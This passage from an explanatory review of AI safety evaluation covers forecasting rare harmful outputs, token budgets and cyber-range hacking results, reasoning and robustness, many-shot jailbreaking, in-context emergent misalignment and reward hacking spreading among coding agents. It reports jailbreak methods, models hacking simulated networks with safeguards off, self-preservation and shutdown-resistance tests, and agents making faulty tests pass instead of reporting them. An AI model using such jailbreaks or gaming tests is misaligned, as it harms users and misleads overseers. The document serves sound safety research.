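Their other proposal concerns which problems to try. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. The motivation comes from a simplified estimator, for which the best number of attempts at a problem with success rate $p$ is proportional to

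$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}.$$

The most informative problems to sample are those with a per-attempt success rate of $p = 1/(2k)$, which for $k=1{,}000$ means problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. Using samples to find out whether an easy problem has a rate of 25% or 75% is wasteful, because the model will solve it within 1,000 attempts either way.

Choosing problems adaptively brings a modest gain. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 64 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and allowed 256 attempts in total. Adaptive choice cut the mean squared error of the predicted pass@1000 from 0.000017 to 0.000006. With equal numbers of attempts per problem, an earlier way of fitting the Beta distribution had an error of 0.030, so the choice of estimator mattered far more. On real benchmarks, they found it hard to isolate any benefit from adaptive choice. It also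 has little advantage when most problems are hard, as is likely when testing a well-defended model, because the easy problems then free up few attempts.

Feng and colleagues studied the related choice between testing more requests and making more attempts at each. With 10,000 attempts in total and the example values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they estimated $\alpha$ most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Few benchmarks have that many requests, and evaluators who have used all of theirs can only make more attempts at each.

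### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A deployed model constantly receives new requests, and the most dangerous one may not resemble anything in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be.

They start with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour of interest in one sampled output. This is informative even if the test produced no harmful answers at all, because a query with a probability of 1% is much closer to causing trouble than one with a probability of one in a billion. They convert each probability $p$ into a score,

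$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the fraction of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the point where $S = 1/n$, which gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed.

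Because of the double logarithm, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. For example, if the top 1% of queries in a test of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$, then $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If that rate holds, it will be about 2.7 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top query in 100,000. The latter is a probability of about 1.7%, although the highest probability in the test was only about 1 in 10,000.

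To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then ran the queries on four versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and a developer with a single forecast would not know whether it was one of them.

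Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword indicating harmful content. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but at least one query in the larger set did. The forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

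Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer overconfident. The misuse forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. In multiple-choice tests of whether Claude would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, the Gumbel forecasts were too low about 24% of the time.

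Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this tendency to overestimate to the way the line is fitted. The method treats the highest of $M$ test scores as a one-in-$(M+1)$ event. On a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average, so the fitted line usually overstates how quickly scores rise. This gives some margin of safety, but it doesn't help if the test lacks a rare kind of query that deployment contains. If one prompt in a hundred million defeats the model, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. When scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the rare ones, no method that uses only the ordinary prompts can forecast better.

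They also found large underestimates when they used toxic prompts from real users to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, an extrapolation of less than tenfold, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two experiments.

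### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample answers from it and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The weighted average then equals the original model's rate of harmful answers, apart from sampling error.

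Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, this matched the results of plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss harmful answers that the original model gives occasionally but the unsafe version almost never gives.

Other methods don't use an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and direct more of their sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, whose probabilities are multiplied to estimate the probability of the event.

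### When the forecasts stop applying

These methods assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Small changes in wording can violate that assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts. For the most effective rewording, the estimate was 19%. Even a perfect measurement of one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what a user can get by rephrasing the request. Angell and colleagues could forecast the worst case across rewordings quite well, but they had split a single set of rewordings at random into test and deployment, which guarantees that both come from the same distribution.

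Attackers also learn from refusals, but Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, and they exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies. An evaluator can still test an adaptive attacker by counting a whole attack, with all its retries, as one trial. If all 299 such trials failed, the earlier calculation would give 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time. This requires running 299 complete attacks, and the result doesn't cover a cleverer attacker. Each step of a long agent run also builds on the previous one, so forecasting these runs takes different methods.

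The choice of judge can affect the estimate more than extrapolation error does. With random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1000 of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another. Their method predicted each figure to within about one percentage point, but that doesn't show which judge was right. A judge that misses harmful answers also weakens the bound from a test with no detected failures. If it catches only half of them, 1,000 such trials limit the rate to 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The definition of failure matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions, the broadest of which also counts harmless non-refusals and gibberish. A definition that doubles the measured failure rate also doubles the number of failures forecast for a deployment, because the forecast is the rate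 times the number of queries.

Finally, these estimates hold only if the model stays the same. Consider a system that starts with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer per attempt, which is about the level that 300,000 trials without a harmful answer can establish. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts is 1%. If the system learns from its users and the rate doubles after every 100 attempts, the rate reaches only about 0.5% by the end, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in the 1,000 attempts is 64%. More trials on the starting version would not have revealed this, because its rate was one in 100,000.

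## Longer runs and larger token budgets

The estimates so far cover many separate attempts at the same request. An agent, a model that uses tools and reads the results, can also put all its computation into one long attempt. It might run a command, read the error message and spend the next hour fixing the cause. Researchers call computation within one attempt "serial" and computation spread over separate attempts "parallel".

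Whether one long run or several short runs work better depends on the task. Suppose an evaluator can spend 10 million tokens. If the task is a chain of steps that takes 3 million tokens to complete, one long run can finish it, while ten runs of 1 million tokens each will all fail. If the task is a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, however long it thinks, one long run has a 10% chance of success, while ten short runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

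A long run soon fills the model's context window. Context compaction replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. The run can then continue for many times the length of the window, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. Evaluators can also allow resubmission, which lets the agent submit an answer, keep working and submit another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the work on how run length and token budget affect scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes an agent's performance with a capability curve, which plots its score against the compute it is allowed to use. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

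### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at AISI. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software engineering tasks), FrontierMath (12 expert-level mathematics problems), HealthBench (100 medical conversations, which a model grades against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions from many fields). They also included earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered ten and five models, bringing the study's total to twelve models.

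Every model used the same simple setup. The maximum budget per run was between 5 and 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the shorter cyber tasks and 100 million on the longest one. Compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens. These budgets count both input and output tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a turn, and most of that is presumably earlier context that the model processed again each turn.

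A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, the only feedback was that the answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct (or its partial score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct one. A separate model stopped any run that produced three equivalent answers in a row. Each model had five runs per task in each condition, but the cyber tests used only oracle feedback.

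For run $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score among its submissions and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run's curve is

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

which is 0 until the best answer arrives and $s_i$ from then on. The capability curve is the average of these over all runs.

Such a curve can never fall, because a model that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one keeps full credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop. The curves therefore show the best answer a model can find within a budget, and a user who takes the final answer may get a worse one.

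The table shows the average gain on each benchmark from raising the budget from the typical published level to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
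| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where all six models were still improving when their budgets ran out. The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because 10 million tokens is less than one and a half times the typical maximum. Over that short range, its curve rose faster than the average for Humanity's Last Exam.

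The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks. The test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to about 1.4 problems, and it varied between models by nearly its own size. The researchers also warn that the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

### Why the same institute reports larger software gains

AISI gives a much larger figure for the two software benchmarks in its own summary of this work: a gain of about 25% when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The difference comes from the starting point. One million tokens is near the bottom of the published range for both benchmarks, whereas McFadyen and colleagues start from the top, at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. By then the models have already made most of the gain. (The summary also doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase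 or a number of percentage points.)

Neither starting point is obviously correct. The published limits for these benchmarks are in hours or turns, and McFadyen and colleagues converted them into tokens based on their own models' speed. A faster model would use more tokens in the same 3.3 hours. A claim about how much extra compute helps is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the two budgets being compared.

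### Harder tasks, steadier success and fewer tokens

Newer models generally did better at large budgets. A new model might solve tasks that no earlier one could, solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these. A model's *reach* is the share of tasks it solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Its *reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach. Its *efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

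This analysis covered the five main benchmarks and the shorter cyber tasks. Reach increased with newer models on all six, most on FrontierMath and the cyber tasks. Reliability increased on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Efficiency is hard to compare across models because a better model can look wasteful when it solves harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern stayed the same. That pattern is an average, however, and AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

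If a new model's main advantage is that it can finish long tasks, a test with a small token budget stops it before that advantage appears. The new model can then score about the same as an older one, even though it could do far more with a larger budget.

### Being told whether an answer is correct

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission raised the share of questions solved from about 24% on the first answer to nearly 50% with oracle feedback and 33% without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

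Feedback probably helped by prompting the model to keep searching after a wrong answer. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro also took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, which is consistent with this explanation. Feedback did not help by telling the model which answer to keep, because both conditions gave credit for any correct submission.

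Whether a test should include this feedback depends on whether a real user would have it. Such feedback is realistic for much of cybersecurity, where an attacker can run each exploit, but not for an expert question that nobody has solved.

McFadyen and colleagues also used the same runs to compare serial and parallel compute. They held the total budget fixed and divided it among up to ten runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, ten short runs beat one long run by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can answer without using tools. The advantage was only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where each run needs many steps to make progress. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget beat a single run only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens.

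The newest models gained the least from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This result is only suggestive because the comparison covered six models and 12 problems, but it fits the other evidence that newer models make better use of a long run.

### Cyber tasks and time horizons

The case for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's shorter tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The study used 71 of them, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that the latest models improved further with over 100 million.

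The Last Ones is a much longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a limit of 10 million and recorded only complete attacks would have scored every model zero.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking test. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could easily account for that difference.

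AISI studied 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would need, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise more steeply than the fitted exponent allows, because even an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by only 60 from a minute to an hour, not 1,000.

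A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This matters for time horizons, a popular way to summarise progress. To estimate one, evaluators fit an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the time each task takes a human. The 80% time horizon is the length of task at which the fitted success rate is 80%. AISI estimated it at several token budgets, counting runs that didn't finish within the budget as failures.

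For the best current models in the analysis, the 80% horizon on cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Twenty times the budget therefore made the horizon only six or seven times as long. It would have grown twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle and the number a task needs grew in proportion to the time it takes a human. So testing with the small budget greatly understated what the models could do, but something other than the budget also limited them.

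The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget is 4.7 months, a 60% steeper slope shortens it to 2.9 months and raises growth over a year from about sixfold to about seventeenfold. Someone who planned safeguards around the slower trend would expect a given capability much too late.

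This calculation combines estimates from different periods, so it is only an illustration. The time horizons are also uncertain, because the time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, and tasks of the same length can need very different numbers of tokens. But the direction of the effect is expected, because the newest models can do the longest tasks, so a low token limit reduces their measured performance the most and flattens the trend.

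### Zero Energy

By December 2026, models had advanced well beyond The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network with stronger defences. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in its earlier exercises, but Zero Energy had no such route, and specialists had reviewed its design for security.

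GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical cost of success:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
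| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The two Astra models had the same success rate, but the newer one took little more than a third of the time and money. A time limit would have made this look like a difference in ability. The median of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs was 42.6 hours, so at least six of them took at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run after 42 hours, it would have recorded a success rate below 50% for a model that succeeded every time.

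That makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure hard to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI acknowledges the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result shows a large gap between Sol and the Astra models on the same test, but it doesn't show that Sol could never break into this network.

AISI obtained these successes with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they do not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, similar to what an attacker with an existing foothold would have, so getting in from outside may be harder. However, AISI considers the results a lower bound on the models' abilities. Cloud systems and real users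 would also give an attacker more ways in, and the test network had neither.

### Telling a real plateau from an artificial one

When a capability curve flattens, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may have stopped it from using more compute. The quickest way to check is to see why the runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' HealthBench tests, the average score barely changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, but at least 99.5% of runs ended because the model repeated its answer, and almost none used up the 10 million tokens. The curve is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with 10 million tokens of useful work. Similarly, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback exhausted the budget.

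On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of runs without feedback were still going when the tokens ran out, so a larger budget could directly affect the result. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs ended at the token limit, how many at a time or turn limit, and how many because the agent stopped making progress. If the score is flat because the agent stopped making progress in every run, more tokens will not help and the method needs to change.

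Changing the method can reveal ability that a longer run does not. The clearest example is HealthBench, where a single run levelled off early, but ten separate runs with the same total budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. For this comparison, the researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.38 as a success. The 78% figure assumes that someone can pick out the best of the ten answers, but it still shows that the models could produce better answers than they did in a single run. Feedback had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 4 levelled off without it but was still improving with it at the limit of 5 million tokens.

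McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than 1 point per tenfold increase. In symbols, they compute

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points. Because $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, the curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

On small benchmarks, a single run can decide how this rule classifies a curve. FrontierMath has 12 problems with five runs each, or 60 runs per model in each condition. One late success adds 1.7 points, which gives a slope of 5.5, so the curve counts as "still rising". If that run had failed, the curve would have counted as flat. Evaluators can reduce this problem with more tasks or more runs, but both are expensive at tens of millions of tokens per run.

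Results also depend on how runs are scored. On The Last Ones, a score that counts only complete attacks stays at zero until a model finishes all 32 steps, while counting completed steps shows whether the model is still advancing. By step count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off within the 100 million tokens allowed, Sonnet after little progress and Mythos at a high level. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is stuck near the beginning or that it has little left to do.

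The token budget at which one model stops improving may be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking the point at which a model's performance stops improving. It is also trying to forecast performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, which remains an open problem.

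### Whether longer reasoning makes safety behaviour firmer

More compute gives a model more time to solve a harmful task, but also more time to notice that it should refuse. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied the second effect in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by attacking OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned before answering. In some tests, the model had to do arithmetic while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks, so the extra reasoning itself seems to have helped.

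Reasoning helped least when the rules were unclear about whether a request was acceptable. This makes sense because a model can check its arithmetic, but thinking longer about an unclear rule may only give it more arguments on both sides. An attacker may also be able to persuade the model to think less or to spend its reasoning on something irrelevant.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller models with published weights, assuming that attackers could not see the reasoning. Without that assumption, longer reasoning made the models less robust. As with repeated attempts, each paragraph of reasoning has a small chance of containing harmful information, so a longer chain is more likely to contain some, even if the final answer is a refusal. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning, but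 people who run a model on their own machines can read all of it.

Longer reasoning can also make a model's judgement worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Claude models, for instance, became more distracted by irrelevant details. On questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned more. These results show that longer reasoning does not always shift a model's propensities in a safe direction, though the researchers chose tasks that would reveal problems, and a model's answers about self-preservation may not match what it would do.

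These findings are compatible. Longer reasoning seems to help when the model has a clear instruction to check its answer against and the attacker can affect only the input. It is less reliable when the instruction is unclear, when the reasoning itself can do harm, or when the question can lead the model to justify an answer it would otherwise reject. An evaluator can't assume that a model that refuses at one reasoning setting will also refuse at a higher one.

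The models in these studies are now old. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs, and credits new safety training. This is encouraging, but the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether either becomes safer as it reasons for longer. Testing that would require running the same attacks on the same model at several reasoning budgets. The Zero Energy tests can't be used for this because AISI ran them without safeguards.

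Even if reasoning makes each step safer, a longer run has more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose extra reasoning cuts the chance of a harmful action from 1% per step to 0.1%, but the agent takes 1,000 steps instead of 10. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from about 10% to 63%. The run becomes safer overall only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

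In practice the steps are not independent, partly because of compaction, which replaces early turns with a summary. For example, a user might tell an agent at the start of a job not to touch the company's live database. If the summary omits that instruction, every step after it carries a higher risk than the steps before. A test that ends before the first compaction cannot detect this. In the setup that McFadyen and colleagues used, this applies to any run whose context stays below 130,000 tokens.

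## Learning from the context window and from stored memory

A model with fixed weights can pick up new behaviour from its input. If a prompt contains twenty customer emails, each followed by a one-line reply, the model will probably answer the next email in one line. This is called in-context learning. Notes in a memory store can carry its effects into later sessions.

Examples can also teach a model something nobody intended. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes classification prompts in which one category's texts were long and the other's were short. Two small models generally began to treat length as a clue to the category after about eight examples, and more examples usually strengthened the bias.

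### Many examples in one prompt

By 2024, context windows could hold hundreds of examples, which Anil and colleagues exploited in an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered. With enough examples, models answered questions they would otherwise have refused. The effect grew as a power law in the number of examples.

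Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replicated part of this work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and proposed a formula for it. They asked the model whether it would make various statements. The prompt included up to 128 similar questions, answered as a particular persona would answer them, for example a psychopath or a narcissist. As they added examples, the probability that the model gave the persona's answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

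Their explanation treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the conversation: either the answers come from the persona, or they come from the usual assistant. Each example is evidence for the persona, but later examples count for less. If $p$ is the probability of the persona's answer after $N$ examples, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log odds with no examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose weight. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one at

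$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The switch can be abrupt. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the persona's answer has a probability of 0.1% with no examples. That probability rises to 1.7% after 8 examples, 5% after 16, 50% after 48 and 96% after 100. An evaluator who stopped at 16 examples would probably conclude that the effect was modest.

Safety training lowers $b$, which delays the switch without preventing it. In the same case, training that cuts the starting probability by another factor of ten, to 0.01%, moves the crossover only from 48 examples to 85. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a related law to models with safety training, and the law accurately predicted when examples would bring back the suppressed behaviour.

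Bigelow and colleagues could also shift $b$ directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. They made these predictions for vector strengths they had left out of the fit, but they had already fitted the formula to complete curves for the same persona at other strengths. An evaluator who has tried 16 examples and wants to predict what happens at 100 has a harder problem, because many combinations of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ fit the early part of the curve about equally well.

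More examples don't always have much effect. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that, on prediction tasks that use tables of data, OpenAI's o3-mini was only about 1.8% more accurate with 512 examples than with 8, and did worse with 512 than with 64. GPT-5-mini gained 4.7%, while a model trained specifically to learn from many examples gained over 15%.

The length of a prompt can also affect a model's behavior by itself. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports tests of agents with padding added to their contexts. At 100,000 tokens, performance had fallen by more than half on both harmless and harmful tasks, even in models with context windows of a million tokens or more. Some models refused more often and others less often. So before attributing a change in behavior to the examples in a long prompt, an evaluator needs to test the model with an equally long prompt of irrelevant text.

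### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

A many-shot attack aims to get an answer to a particular harmful question, but bad examples on one topic can also change a model's answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first noticed it in models fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), Afonin and colleagues showed that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse.

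Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and invite it to continue a pattern. To separate these, they took eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and presented the same words in two ways. In one version, each piece was an assistant's reply to a user, and the prompt ended with a new question for the assistant to answer. In the other, the advice appeared as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten sets of advice on each topic and asked 64 test questions each time.

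Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often with the assistant format than with the document format, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for sports. With the document format, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The gap was about as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or health. One user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the assistant-format examples, Gemini recommended cutting off existing social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adjustment. After the document excerpts, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

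When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue the style of the financial documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction produced no misaligned answers when paired with safe advice of the same length, so the effect requires both harmful content and a cue to imitate it.

The effect also requires a susceptible model. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies and the prompt asked it to continue, but less than 2% of the time when the same advice appeared as tool output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between the two formats. Even on Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. This is the opposite of the many-shot pattern, so evaluators can't assume the longest prompt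 is the most dangerous.

In four tests, between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned. Adding a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence cut this to zero in all four. Each test had 105 answers, so by the $3/n$ rule the true rate could still be almost 3%. The researchers did not try attacks optimised to get around the message.

Results from prompted models may also be a poor guide to fine-tuned models, and vice versa. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on questions that resemble its training data, and that models prompted to adopt an evil persona don't show this pattern.

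### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents increasingly work in teams, so an agent's context often includes what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether cheating can spread through that context. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He instructed the agents not to write code that targeted specific tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

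Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the cheat itself. When Vaid controlled the contents of the record, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the instructions included a routine-looking sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

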